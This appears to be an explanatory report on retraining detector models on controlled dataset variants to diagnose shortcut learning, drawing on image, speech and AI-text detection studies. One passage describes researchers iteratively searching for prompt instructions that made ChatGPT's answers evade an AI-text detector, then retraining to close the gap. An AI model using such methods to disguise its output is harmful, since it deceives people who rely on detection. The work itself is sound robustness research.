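# Retraining detector models on controlled dataset variants to test what features they learn

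## What the method is and which question it answers

A detector is a model that sorts inputs into two or more classes, such as photographs and generated images, human and synthetic voices, or honest and dishonest answers from a language model. Developers train detectors on labelled examples, but the labels don't show which features matter. A detector can therefore score well for reasons its developers never intended and may not know about. To check for this, researchers can run a retraining test, in which they change a property of the training data that they suspect the detector relies on, train the same kind of model again with the same settings, and compare the two models' scores.

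### Training and scoring a detector

*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure in general form. The procedure starts with a labelled dataset split into a training part and an evaluation part. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to minimise a loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, on the training part. The trained model then gives every evaluation input a score, and a higher score means that the input looks more like the positive class, say "generated". The evaluator picks a threshold and counts every input that scores above it as positive. A generated image that scores below the threshold is a miss, and a real photograph that scores above it is a false alarm.

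Papers in this field often report three summary numbers. Suppose an evaluation set contains ten images. The five generated images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.15, and the five real images score 0.75, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector gets four generated and four real images right, so its accuracy is 80%. At 0.78, it gets all five real images right but misses three of the five generated ones, so accuracy falls to 70% even though no score has changed.

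AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, so it needs no threshold. The ten images make 25 pairs of one generated and one real image, and the generated image has the higher score in 19 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking.

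The equal error rate, common in speech research, is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example misses one generated image in five and raises a false alarm on one real image in five, so its equal error rate is 20%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 50%. A value above 50% indicates that the detector ranks the classes mostly the wrong way round. Reversing the order of the scores in the example would give an equal error rate of 80% and an AUROC of 0.24.

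### Why a high score does not identify the features

The test data normally comes from the same source as the training data, so any accidental regularity in one is also present in the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but at least three rules could have produced that result. It could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule it used. When the researchers broke the link between location and class, performance dropped to chance, which showed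 that the network had relied on location.

A less artificial version of this problem arises with detectors of generated images. Suppose a dataset stores its real photographs as JPEG files and its generated images as PNG files, which *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes as common. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint marks in the pixels, while PNG does neither. The detector is supposed to use the traces left by the image generator, which are called the target signal. The compression marks are a confound, a property that differs between the classes in the dataset but isn't part of the target signal. If the trained detector relies on these marks, they are called a shortcut.

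A confound is therefore a property of a dataset, while a shortcut is a property of a trained model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction, but calls the dataset property a "spurious correlation". It also recommends using "confounder" only for a common cause that makes two other things vary together. This report uses "confound" more loosely, as experimenters do, to mean something that varies along with the thing under study and could explain the result instead.

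The experimenter has to decide what counts as the target signal based on the detector's purpose, because no experiment on the detector can determine it. The survey's running example is a classifier that is supposed to separate land birds from water birds but learns to rely on the background. For someone sorting the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the target signal and the bird a distraction. Similarly, JPEG marks are a valid target signal for a tool that works out how many times a file has been compressed.

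### Where the method comes from

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) showed that a classifier can learn to recognize which dataset an image came from. In a test called Name That Dataset, Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve object recognition datasets and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the source of each image. It was right 39% of the time, where chance is 8%. Even when the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier could tell five datasets apart with 61% accuracy, where chance is 20%. The two classes in a detector's training set often come from different sources too, so a detector can often separate them by source instead of learning the difference it is meant to detect. Torralba and Efros also tested systems that classify images as containing a car or not, and their average precision (a ranking score) averaged 53.4% on the dataset they had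 trained on and 27.5% on the others.

Geirhos and colleagues later grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning". In one case, a classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. They also listed four factors that influence which rule a network learns: architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation procedure. An experiment that attributes the learned rule to the data therefore has to hold the other three fixed while the data change.

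The method also draws on the ablation experiment, a routine tool in machine learning. Researchers remove one component from a system, retrain the system and attribute the change in score to the missing component. In a retraining test, the component is a property of the data. Remove-and-retrain tests of explanation methods similarly remove the pixels that an explanation marks as important.

### The four steps

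1. Name a suspected confound. It has to be specific enough to change. "File format" qualifies; "the fakes look different somehow" does not.
2. Build a dataset variant, a copy of the dataset in which that one property no longer separates the classes. In the running example the experimenter could compress all the generated images in the same way as the photographs, and leave the pictures and their labels otherwise alone.
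3. Retrain with the same training recipe: the same architecture, starting weights, preprocessing, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and stopping rule.
4. Compare the old and the new detector on several test sets, such as the original one, one without the confound, and one from a different source altogether.

The reasoning behind the third step is the one that Sahidullah and colleagues state for their own framework. If everything except the data stays fixed, differences in the scores trace back to the data. (Chance differences between training runs are the obvious exception, and an experimenter has to measure them.)

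The fourth step requires several test sets because results on a single one can be misleading. Suppose the old detector reaches 99% on the original test set and 70% once all the images have the same compression, while the new one reaches 90% on both. On the original test set alone, removing the confound seems to have made the detector worse. The second test set shows that the old detector's lead disappears once the difference in file format is removed.

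### Changing the inputs instead of the training

A frozen test takes less compute than retraining because it keeps the detector's trained weights and changes only the test inputs. For example, a researcher can compress some generated images, run them through the existing detector, and see whether it starts to classify them as real.

The horse Clever Hans, who gave shortcut learning one of its older names, appeared to understand spoken questions. Investigators found that he was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see a face. This was a frozen test, because the horse stayed the same while the input changed. The equivalent of a retraining test would have been to school a second horse from the beginning with the questioners out of sight. It could have shown whether the schooling could produce a horse that understood questions, but it would have given only indirect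 evidence about what Hans himself was doing.

Frozen tests have their own weakness, because the change may damage the target signal along with the confound. Compression, for example, can erase a generator's traces, so even a detector that uses the right evidence would fail. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) address this problem for synthetic speech detectors in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They prefer to alter the non-speech parts of a recording, arguing that traces of the synthesis are weakest there. When they instead filtered out all sound below 2 kHz from both classes, every detector they tested got worse, which they interpreted as a loss of legitimate evidence rather than a sign of a shortcut.

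Their preferred change may be less controlled than they suggest. They added four seconds of silence or noise to each recording, but their detectors take in only about four seconds of audio. Unless they cropped the recordings first, padding at the start would have pushed nearly all of the speech outside the detectors' input. Padding at the end avoids this problem, and it also sharply increased the errors of the detector with standard training.

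A retrained model has seen the altered kind of input throughout its training, so its errors on that input cannot be due to unfamiliarity. Retraining requires the training data, the full recipe and computing time, and it produces a model with different weights from the one originally under suspicion. Some studies change training and test data together, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an effect. *Beyond Silence* (2024), another study of synthetic speech, avoids this by altering only one phase or one class at a time.

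### Three claims that need different evidence

"The detector has learned file format" can mean at least three things, and reports on detectors often slide from one to another.

It can mean that the confound predicts the label in this dataset. This is a claim about the data, so it can be checked without the detector. For file formats, it is enough to count how often each format appears in each class. Less visible properties can be compared statistically. Rubio and colleagues measured quantities such as the length of the opening silence in genuine and synthetic recordings. They found that measures of non-speech strongly separated the classes in the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a public series of challenges for detecting synthetic speech.

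Training new models can also answer the question about data. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, returned to Name That Dataset with three very large image collections. They reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version, using almost the same recipe. The network trained on the full images named the right collection 82.0% of the time. The network trained on object outlines alone was right 73.2% of the time, and the one trained on images reduced to their average colour was right 48.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Average colour therefore carries some information about which collection an image came from, but these results don't show whether the network that scored 82.0% used it.

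The second possible meaning is that this training recipe produces a model that uses the confound when it is present. Recipes differ in which predictive properties their models learn to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that their fully connected network relied on the location of the stars and moons, but that a convolutional network would not have, because its design makes absolute position hard to use.

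Retraining tests address this claim most directly, and an experimenter can use them either to remove a confound or to plant one. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) applied MP3 compression to all the human recordings in a dataset's training and test data, and left the synthetic ones untouched. The equal error rate of a classical statistical detector (a Gaussian mixture model) fell from 7.92% to 0.00%. When they kept the same training data but compressed the synthetic test recordings instead of the human ones, the equal error rate rose to 99.99%, because the detector now scored almost all the synthetic recordings as more likely to be human than the human ones.

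The same manipulation with loudness, which they set to a random level for each altered file, barely changed the detector's error rate, which was 7.61% in the first arrangement and 8.44% in the second. The recipe may be insensitive to loudness, or the random levels may have overlapped too much with those of the untouched files to be useful, but the error rates alone are not enough to tell which. The compression, by contrast, covered every file of one class and none of the other. Natural confounds are often less consistent, so the result shows what the recipe can pick up, but not that it would do so from a weaker correlation.

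Finally, the sentence can mean that the original trained weights, as published or deployed, rely on file format. The frozen test gives the most direct evidence about this claim, as long as the change leaves the target signal intact. A retraining test requires an inference from the new model to the old one, and that inference is weakest when the score hardly changes. If a detector trained without the difference in file format does as well as the old one on images that all have the same compression, then the new detector found enough other evidence, whether generator traces or another confound. The old detector may still have been using compression marks, since they were available during its training.

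## Choosing a suspected confound and building the dataset variants

A retraining test can only examine a confound that someone has thought of, so the first step is to look for possible confounds. Most come from how people built the dataset, since different people usually handled the two classes and used different software.

### Comparing the classes

The easiest way to look for a confound is to compare the files themselves. For images and recordings, the experimenter lists the format, dimensions, compression settings, duration and sampling rate of every file, and looks for values that are more common in one class. For text, the list would include length, paragraph breaks, punctuation and leftover markup. The list should also include the source of each example.

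*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compared the human and AI texts in several collections. In the collection for a shared task at the COLING 2025 conference, the human texts averaged 260 words and 7.1 paragraphs, and the AI texts 238 words and 3.8 paragraphs. In the collection for PAN 2025, a text forensics competition, the human texts averaged 14.1 grammatical errors and the AI texts 6.4. Much of the human writing in the PAN collection came from fiction, including old books on Project Gutenberg, and from writers told to disguise their style. A detector trained on it could gain a lot of accuracy by recognising those sources.

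It's safer to plot the whole distribution for each class than to compare averages, which can hide important differences. For example, one detector wrongly flagged a group of human texts that averaged 4.1 paragraphs but had a median of 1.

Other suspects come from knowledge of the field. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, point out that popular chest X-ray datasets contain many images of patients already treated for a collapsed lung. The chest drain used in treatment is visible in the image, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. If nobody has a suspect, researchers can look through the examples that an ordinary model keeps getting wrong for something they have in common, because those may be the examples where a confound and the label disagree.

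### Training a classifier on the suspect alone

The experimenter next measures how well the suspected property predicts the label by itself. They reduce every example to that property, say the number of paragraphs, and train a very small classifier on the detector's training split, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree with a few branches. They then compute its AUROC on the test split. Repeating this with shuffled labels shows how far the AUROC can differ from 0.5 by chance.

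No training is needed to calculate the AUROC of a property that is either present or absent. If the property occurs in a share *a* of the positives and a share *b* of the negatives, its AUROC is 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. For example, if 70% of the AI texts in a dataset and 20% of the human texts have only one paragraph, that property alone gives an AUROC of 0.75.

A high score doesn't show that any detector uses the property, but it helps decide which retraining tests are worth the computing time. A suspect with an AUROC of 0.95 is a better candidate than one with 0.52. Several weak properties can be more predictive in combination, so it also helps to train one more small classifier on all the suspects together.

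The property should also be narrow. Pudasaini and colleagues used a text's compression ratio under gzip, a common compression program, as one of their features. This ratio depends on the text's length and subject, but also on how repetitive the text is, and repetitiveness may be a real trait of machine writing. A classifier that uses the ratio could therefore do well because of the target signal rather than the confound.

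The same small classifier can also check the finished variant. It should now score at chance, and if it doesn't, the variant still contains the confound.

### Writing down what each outcome would mean

Almost any result of a retraining test can look like confirmation afterwards. Researchers can interpret a drop in score as evidence that the detector relied on the suspected confound, and no drop as evidence that it found some other shortcut. They can guard against this by writing down, before training, how they will interpret each result, which test sets they will use, and how large a difference will count.

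Suppose the suspected confound is paragraph breaks, and the variant removes them from both classes. The experimenter might write in the plan that if the old detector does much worse on texts without breaks, but the new one does nearly as well on them as the old one did on the originals, then the old detector used the breaks, but the same training recipe can produce a nearly as accurate detector without them. If the new detector also does badly, either the breaks were most of the evidence or removing them damaged something else, and the plan should name the check that will decide between the two. If the old detector does equally well with and without breaks, the suspicion was probably wrong.

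### Seven ways to build a variant

The methods below differ mainly in how much else they change.

The most obvious way to build a variant is to delete the suspected confound from every example. Speech researchers trim the silences from recordings, and in text, each line break can be replaced with a space. Deletion keeps every example in the dataset and leaves nothing of the property for a detector to use. But many properties can't be deleted, since every recording has some loudness and every image has some size.

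For those properties, the experimenter can equalise the classes by processing both until they have the same value. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this to their test data in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, cutting the human and AI answers to each question to the length of the shortest. Such processing can discard information, in this case the ends of the longer answers. Image researchers similarly compress real and generated images with the same settings. Boland and colleagues describe a pneumonia study by Ahmed and colleagues in which normalising, cropping and otherwise standardising the X-rays reduced the influence of the dataset's biases. Equalising many properties at once like this is useful for building a better detector, but it can't show which of them the old detector had used.

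Selecting matched examples leaves the images unaltered, so it introduces no new artefacts. In the chest drain example, the experimenter would keep only the X-rays without a drain, or keep the same proportion of drains in both classes. However, someone has to label the confound in every image, and the combinations the method needs most, such as healthy lungs with a drain, may be very rare.

Randomising means setting the property at random, regardless of the label. For example, an experimenter could save each image at a JPEG quality drawn at random from the same range for both classes. The detector is then trained on many values of the property and can learn to ignore them, whereas a detector trained on equalised data may fail when tested on a different value. Researchers who train probes for lie detection do something similar when they assemble statements in which the suspected confound and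 the label vary independently. Randomising has a limit, because many kinds of processing can't be undone. An experimenter can add compression to a file but can't remove it, so the original difference may remain.

Reversing the link gives the property to the opposite class. This is most useful in a test set, where a detector that follows the confound gets the answers backwards. That happened when Shim and colleagues moved MP3 compression from the human recordings to the synthetic ones. Boland and colleagues planted a small square in every diseased chest X-ray in a training set. The network they trained on it found all of the diseased test images that had the square and none of those that lacked it. A reversed training set still contains the shortcut, so it only shows whether the training recipe produces a detector that follows the property in either direction.

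A more ambitious approach is to pair each example with a near copy that differs only in the target signal. For example, image researchers pass a photograph through part of a generator and use the reconstruction as the generated example. Both versions then have the same subject, framing and lighting, so pairing also controls for confounds that nobody has thought of. But the copies contain only the traces left by this way of copying, and a real generator may leave others. Any step applied only to the copies, such as an extra save, also becomes a perfect confound.

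Finally, the experimenter can add more varied examples to a class so that the suspected property varies within it, for example by generating a language model's answers with several prompts instead of one. This leaves the existing examples unchanged and makes the dataset more like the data the detector will be used on. But new data change many things at once, so if the detector improves, the suspected property may have had little to do with it.

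### Graded variants

Several of these methods can produce a graded series of variants, in which the confound ranges from equally common in both classes to present in every example of one class and none of the other. If a share *p* of the positives and 1 − *p* of the negatives carry a mark, the formula above gives the mark an AUROC of *p*, so the series runs from 0.5 to 1 in steps of known size. It's important to state the rate for both classes, because a mark on 75% of the positives has an AUROC of 0.75 if 25% of the negatives also carry it, but 0.875 if none do.

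A graded series is useful because natural confounds rarely predict the label perfectly. If the small classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.8 using the real confound, the experimenter can see how a planted mark that is about as predictive affects the detector. The comparison is rough, since the planted mark may be easier or harder for the network to learn than the real confound.

Boland and colleagues ran a partial series of this kind as the baseline for a training method they proposed. They trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and, separately, malignant lesions in close-up pictures of skin. They added one of three marks to the training images: faint noise over the whole picture, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. They call the strength of the link between mark and diagnosis the mark's prevalence. In the test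 images, the mark was equally common in both classes, so it could not help the networks tell the classes apart. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for the networks trained the ordinary way.

| Prevalence in training | Chest: noise | Chest: fixed square | Chest: random square | Skin: noise | Skin: fixed square | Skin: random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks at all | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
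| 75% | 0.681 | 0.686 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.763 | 0.784 |
| 85% | 0.621 | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| 95% | 0.579 | 0.597 | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.645 | 0.651 |
| 100% | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.521 | 0.600 | 0.612 |

No level in this table was safe. A fixed square with 75% prevalence already lowered the chest X-ray network's score by about 0.07. The damage also depended on how easy the mark was to find, at least while the link between mark and disease was imperfect. At 75%, the chest network detected 39 percentage points more of the diseased lungs with the fixed square than without it, compared with 20 points for a randomly placed square. At 100%, the gap was at least 99 points for both.

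A network can also learn useful features that it doesn't rely on when a confound is present. At 100% prevalence, the chest network trained with the randomly placed square scored 0.704 on images with no squares, not far below the 0.754 of the network trained without squares. It had therefore learned a fair amount about collapsed lungs, but it scored only 0.554 on the marked test set because it relied on the square when there was one.

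The series has no balanced variant. Its reference networks saw no marks in training, so the marks in the test images were new to them. The reference network for skin found 86% of the malignant lesions without noise and only 45% of those with it. This gap can't be due to a shortcut, because that network saw no noise in training. The gap was smaller, at 25 points, for the network trained with 75% prevalence. A balanced variant, with 50% prevalence, would have shown how much of the loss in the noise columns comes from the link with the label and how much from the noise itself.

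The validation data need as much care as the training data because they determine when training stops. Boland and colleagues used validation images in which the mark was balanced, so relying on the mark did not improve a network's validation performance. When they gave the validation images the same confound as the training images, a larger network showed much clearer signs of relying on the mark. Most developers have only confounded validation data, so the figures in the table may well understate the effect on their networks.

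### When the variant itself is faulty

Removing a confound can damage the target signal, just as it can in a frozen test. The experimenter can measure this damage with a second dataset that never contained the confound. They apply the same processing to both of its classes, retrain, and compare the result with a detector trained and tested on the untouched files. Any drop in performance comes from the processing. If no such dataset is available, the experimenter can retrain with the processing applied at several strengths. A score that keeps falling after the small classifier has reached chance suggests damage, though this is weaker evidence.

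Removal can also be incomplete or leave a new mark. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe both problems in tests of explanation methods. Images carry the same information in many pixels, so deleting some of them can leave the classes just as easy to separate. Subtracting an unwanted pattern from every image may fail too, because the retrained model can learn to recognise the subtraction. A researcher can check for new marks by processing a random half of one class and training a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the classifier succeeds, the processing leaves a detectable trace, and both classes must go through it in the same way.

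Masks cause a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a researcher paints a black rectangle over the metal token that identified the hospital in the X-rays described by Geirhos and colleagues. If each hospital puts its token in a different corner, the rectangle's position still identifies the hospital.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage and describe it with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another, in bits. Let C be the class, M the mask, and X the image after something has filled the masked area. Then

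I(X; C) = I(X; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X)

The left side is all the information about the class that a retrained classifier could learn from the image. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the image adds once the mask is known, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the image is known.

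In their example, a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right, with both equally common. If the mask covers the object completely, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0 bits. The mask reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the masked area is solid black, the mask is fully visible in the image, so it adds no further information and the third term is 0. The total is then 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy without the object. If the filling hides the mask completely, the third term rises to 1 bit and the total falls to 0.

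Rong and colleagues therefore fill the gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels, which makes the outline harder to see. Researchers still use their method to guard against this leak, for instance in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). An experimenter can check a variant directly by training a small classifier on the masks alone, as black-and-white pictures. If the classifier beats chance, the masks contain information about the class, and the filling has to hide them.

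The shape of a mask still matters when its outline is hidden, because some shapes remove more content than others. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) removed half of every picture in a dataset of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed pixels scattered at random, but 28% when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Random control masks therefore have to match the original masks in shape and size. The easiest way to do this is to shuffle the original masks among the examples.

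Selecting examples leaves each file unchanged, but it can change more than the suspected confound. Most collapsed lungs without a chest drain have not been treated yet, and they may look different in other ways. Matching human and AI texts on the number of paragraphs would probably change their length and subject too. To check for such changes, researchers can repeat the whole comparison of the classes on the selected examples, and compare the kept examples with the dropped ones. Selection also shrinks the dataset, which can lower a score by itself, so the comparison of scores needs a control dataset of the same size.

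### Broadening in practice: text detectors and the single prompt

Broadening can be hard to interpret, even though it seems the least disruptive method. An experiment on text detectors by Park and colleagues shows this. They examined a detector that its developers had trained on HC3, a corpus of questions with answers from people and from an early version of ChatGPT. Such corpora usually contain AI answers to only one standard prompt per task. The researchers suspected that the detector had learned how ChatGPT answers that prompt rather than how it writes in general.

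The researchers searched for instructions that would make the features disappear, rather than counting features in the corpus. A language model compared a few of its own answers with human ones, listed ten differences, and turned each into an instruction to write more like the humans. The researchers kept the instructions that fooled the detector most often and repeated the process six times. One search ended with instructions to use witty remarks and irony, humour or sarcasm, detailed examples and jargon, and a structured answer. The detector seems to have treated a plain, humourless style as a sign of AI.

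These searches could make the detector perform much worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.62 on answers that the June 2023 version of ChatGPT gave to questions from a Reddit forum. On passages that ChatGPT had continued from Wikipedia text, it fell from 0.92 to 0.45, which is worse than random guessing.

To support the claim that the features were specific to the training corpus, they ran the same texts through two detectors that had not been trained on it. With the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, these detectors' scores fell less on the forum questions than the trained detector's did, as expected. With the June version, the score of one of them, which measures how predictable a text is, fell from 0.97 to 0.56, slightly further than the trained detector's. The instructions had evidently changed the June model's writing in ways that would make it harder for other detectors to identify as well.

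The researchers then took 2,000 new forum questions and collected three answers to each: one from a person, one from ChatGPT with the standard prompt, and one from ChatGPT with the extra instructions. They trained the existing detector further on these answers. Its AUROC on the June model's deceptive answers rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 in all three test sets. It also improved on ordinary answers and on texts that other researchers' methods had disguised, though it improved least on texts that a separate paraphrasing model had rewritten.

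They had reasoned that if prompt-specific shortcuts were to blame, more varied training data should help. But 2,000 extra questions might help for many other reasons, so an improvement wouldn't by itself show that shortcuts were the cause. A comparison in which they left out one kind of answer at a time is more informative. They measured the average probability the detector gave that an AI text was written by a human, so lower is better. For the June model's deceptive answers, this was 58% before the further training. Training on human and standard answers alone reduced it to 9%, and adding the varied answers reduced it to 0.4%, so most of the improvement came without the varied answers. For the March model, the figures were 28%, 26% and 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding them.

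This is decent evidence that variety mattered, but it isn't a clean retraining test. The detector started from its old weights instead of from scratch, and the full training set had twice as many AI answers as the reduced ones. A detector that has seen more AI text may label more texts as AI, and the comparison included no human texts to check for this.

The experiment also used an earlier generation of language models. More recent work by Pudasaini and colleagues suggests that dataset-specific cues are still a problem, although they studied whole collections rather than prompts. They trained simple classifiers on 30 measurable features of a text and scored them with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI with the share of AI texts flagged, here on a scale of 100. Classifiers trained on the PAN collection scored 95 to 97 on PAN texts but only 67 to 77 on the COLING collection,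 no better than the roughly 77 that, by their counts, calling every text AI would score. On newer models, which texts the classifiers missed depended on the training collection. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of texts from GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those from Gemini 3 Pro, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% and 18%, respectively.

For the COLING classifier, paragraph count was the most influential feature. Among the texts it classified correctly, the AI texts had a median of one paragraph and the human texts a median of 17. It also flagged as AI about three quarters of the human texts in a test sample of 10,000, and half or more of those had a single paragraph. This makes paragraph count a strong candidate for a confound, but Pudasaini and colleagues inferred its influence by applying an explanation method to the finished classifier. They did not retrain it on texts without line breaks,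 a variant that would be easy to build.

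## Retraining with identical settings

The experimenter retrains the detector on each dataset variant and changes nothing else. This is difficult because published descriptions often leave out parts of the training recipe, and some settings must change when the data change.

### What has to be public

A full retraining test requires the original data with its split into training, validation and test sets, the training code, the preprocessing, the starting weights, the hyperparameters and the rule for choosing the final model. Preprocessing is easy to overlook. For example, if the code shrinks every image before training, it may blur away most of the compression marks, and retraining on a variant without those marks would then make little difference.

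Researchers can also supply their own data when the code is public. For *Spoofing attack augmentation* (2023), researchers generated synthetic speech with controlled changes to the synthesiser, then trained three speech detectors on it using public code and default settings. Equal error rates were at or near zero when the training and test speech came from the same synthesiser configuration, and higher when the configurations differed.

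Researchers can still run some tests when developers release only the data, the code or the weights. If only the data are public, researchers can train their own detector on the variants. This shows what a detector can learn from the dataset, but not what it learns under the published training procedure. If the code is public but the data aren't, they can add a confound to another dataset and check whether a detector trained with that code learns it. If only the weights are public, they can test the model without changing its weights or train it further on new examples.

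### Reproducing the published score

The first run uses the original data and shows whether the experimenter has reproduced the training procedure correctly. If the published weights are available, it helps to score them before training, because any difference from the published score must then come from the evaluation. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied a model that finds diseased areas in photographs of grapevines. The same weights had a mean average precision of 0.845 with one evaluation program and 0.836 with another.

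Even after a successful reproduction, the published score is a poor baseline for the variants because it often comes from a single training run, and another run with the same settings can give a different score. *Bridging the Spoof Gap* (2023) mentions a published speech detector whose equal error rate ranges from 1.19% to 2.06% depending on the seed. When Wang repeated the grape model's training with four more seeds, the first run was the best of the five, at 0.836 against an average of 0.825. A variant that had no effect would therefore be expected to score about one percentage point below that first run.

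Comparison tables can be even less consistent. One table in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), a paper on detecting generated images, combines scores copied from earlier papers with scores from official weights or reproductions. Experimenters should therefore compare each variant with a baseline they retrained themselves, and use the published score only to check their reproduction. If the reproduction fails for reasons they can't identify, the test can still show what the rebuilt detector learns, but it provides much less evidence about the published one.

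### Settings that can't all stay the same

An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a smaller dataset gives fewer weight updates per epoch. One of Wang's variants had 2,354 training images instead of 2,631. With eight images per update, 50 epochs give about 14,700 updates instead of 16,400. When datasets differ in size like this, the experimenter can hold either the number of epochs or the number of updates constant, but not both.

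This choice can affect which features the detector learns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks that quickly learn to use a digit's colour, the shortcut, and only later rely mainly on the digit itself. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simple task, the shortcut eventually suppresses the useful feature. Longer training could therefore make the detector rely either less or more on a shortcut. The experimenter can train the variant both ways and see whether the conclusion changes. Using smaller batches to make up the missing updates can also change what the detector learns, because batch size affected the balance between shortcut and useful features in the digit experiments.

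The developers tuned the hyperparameters on the confounded data, so the settings may suit a detector that relies on compression marks better than one that relies on generator traces. Keeping these settings tests the published recipe, but finding out what a detector could achieve on the variant requires tuning them again. To measure the difference, the experimenter can run an equally large search for better settings on the original data and on the variant. If the variant's score recovers, the old settings caused part of the drop. Recording the values that the software actually used also helps, because Wang let the training software choose the learning rate, and such automatic choices can change with the dataset.

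The rule for choosing the final model can also favour a shortcut, as it did when Boland and colleagues used confounded validation images. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected chest X-rays so that, in the training and validation sets, every enlarged heart appeared in a front-to-back X-ray and every normal one in a back-to-front X-ray. The version of the network they kept, which did best on the validation set, reached 97.9% accuracy there but only 39.6% on test images with the opposite pairing. Experimenters can examine this problem without extra training by running every arm to full length, saving the weights after each epoch, and choosing the final model twice, once with the original validation set and once with one that lacks the confound.

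Many detectors start from a pretrained backbone, a network already trained on a large general dataset. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that biases from this earlier training can persist even when the new dataset has been cleaned of them. However, Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fairly small changes to the new data could correct inherited biases, often with little loss of performance.

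The result probably depends partly on how much of the backbone the recipe retrains. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that layers throughout the network contribute to shortcuts, and that the early layers are mostly responsible for encoding the misleading feature. If a recipe freezes the backbone and trains only a final layer, a dataset variant can't change that encoding. The extra run here, which starts from random weights or a different backbone, should include both the original data and the variant, because the new starting point may change the score on either.

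### The control arms

A retraining test needs more than one old and one new detector. Each arm below uses the same code and settings.

1. The original data, retrained. This is the baseline for all the other arms.
2. A size-matched control, if the variant has fewer examples than the original. It uses a random subset of the original data with as many examples of each class as the variant, so it also gets the same number of updates. Drawing a new subset for each seed prevents one unusual subset from deciding the result.
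3. A variant in which similar processing changes an irrelevant property. If the main variant covers a hospital's metal token in each X-ray, this one could cover an equally large area of empty background. A similar drop in both would suggest that the processing caused it.
4. Several seeds in every arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language model training, treats these repeats as a control condition because they show how much the results vary when nothing has changed. In that study, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

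Comparisons between dataset variants can mislead unless models are also retrained with identical settings. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose error rate seemed to fall from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. All those runs used the same seed. With three new seeds, the average error rate was between 3.97% and 4.07% at all four training set sizes. One step of the original improvement was statistically significant, but the confidence interval accounted only for the choice of test items, not for variation between training runs.

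### How much the seed matters

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The spread in accuracy depended on how the photographs were changed, and on brightened ones the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

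A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones, so an experimenter can't use the validation score to pick a typical run.

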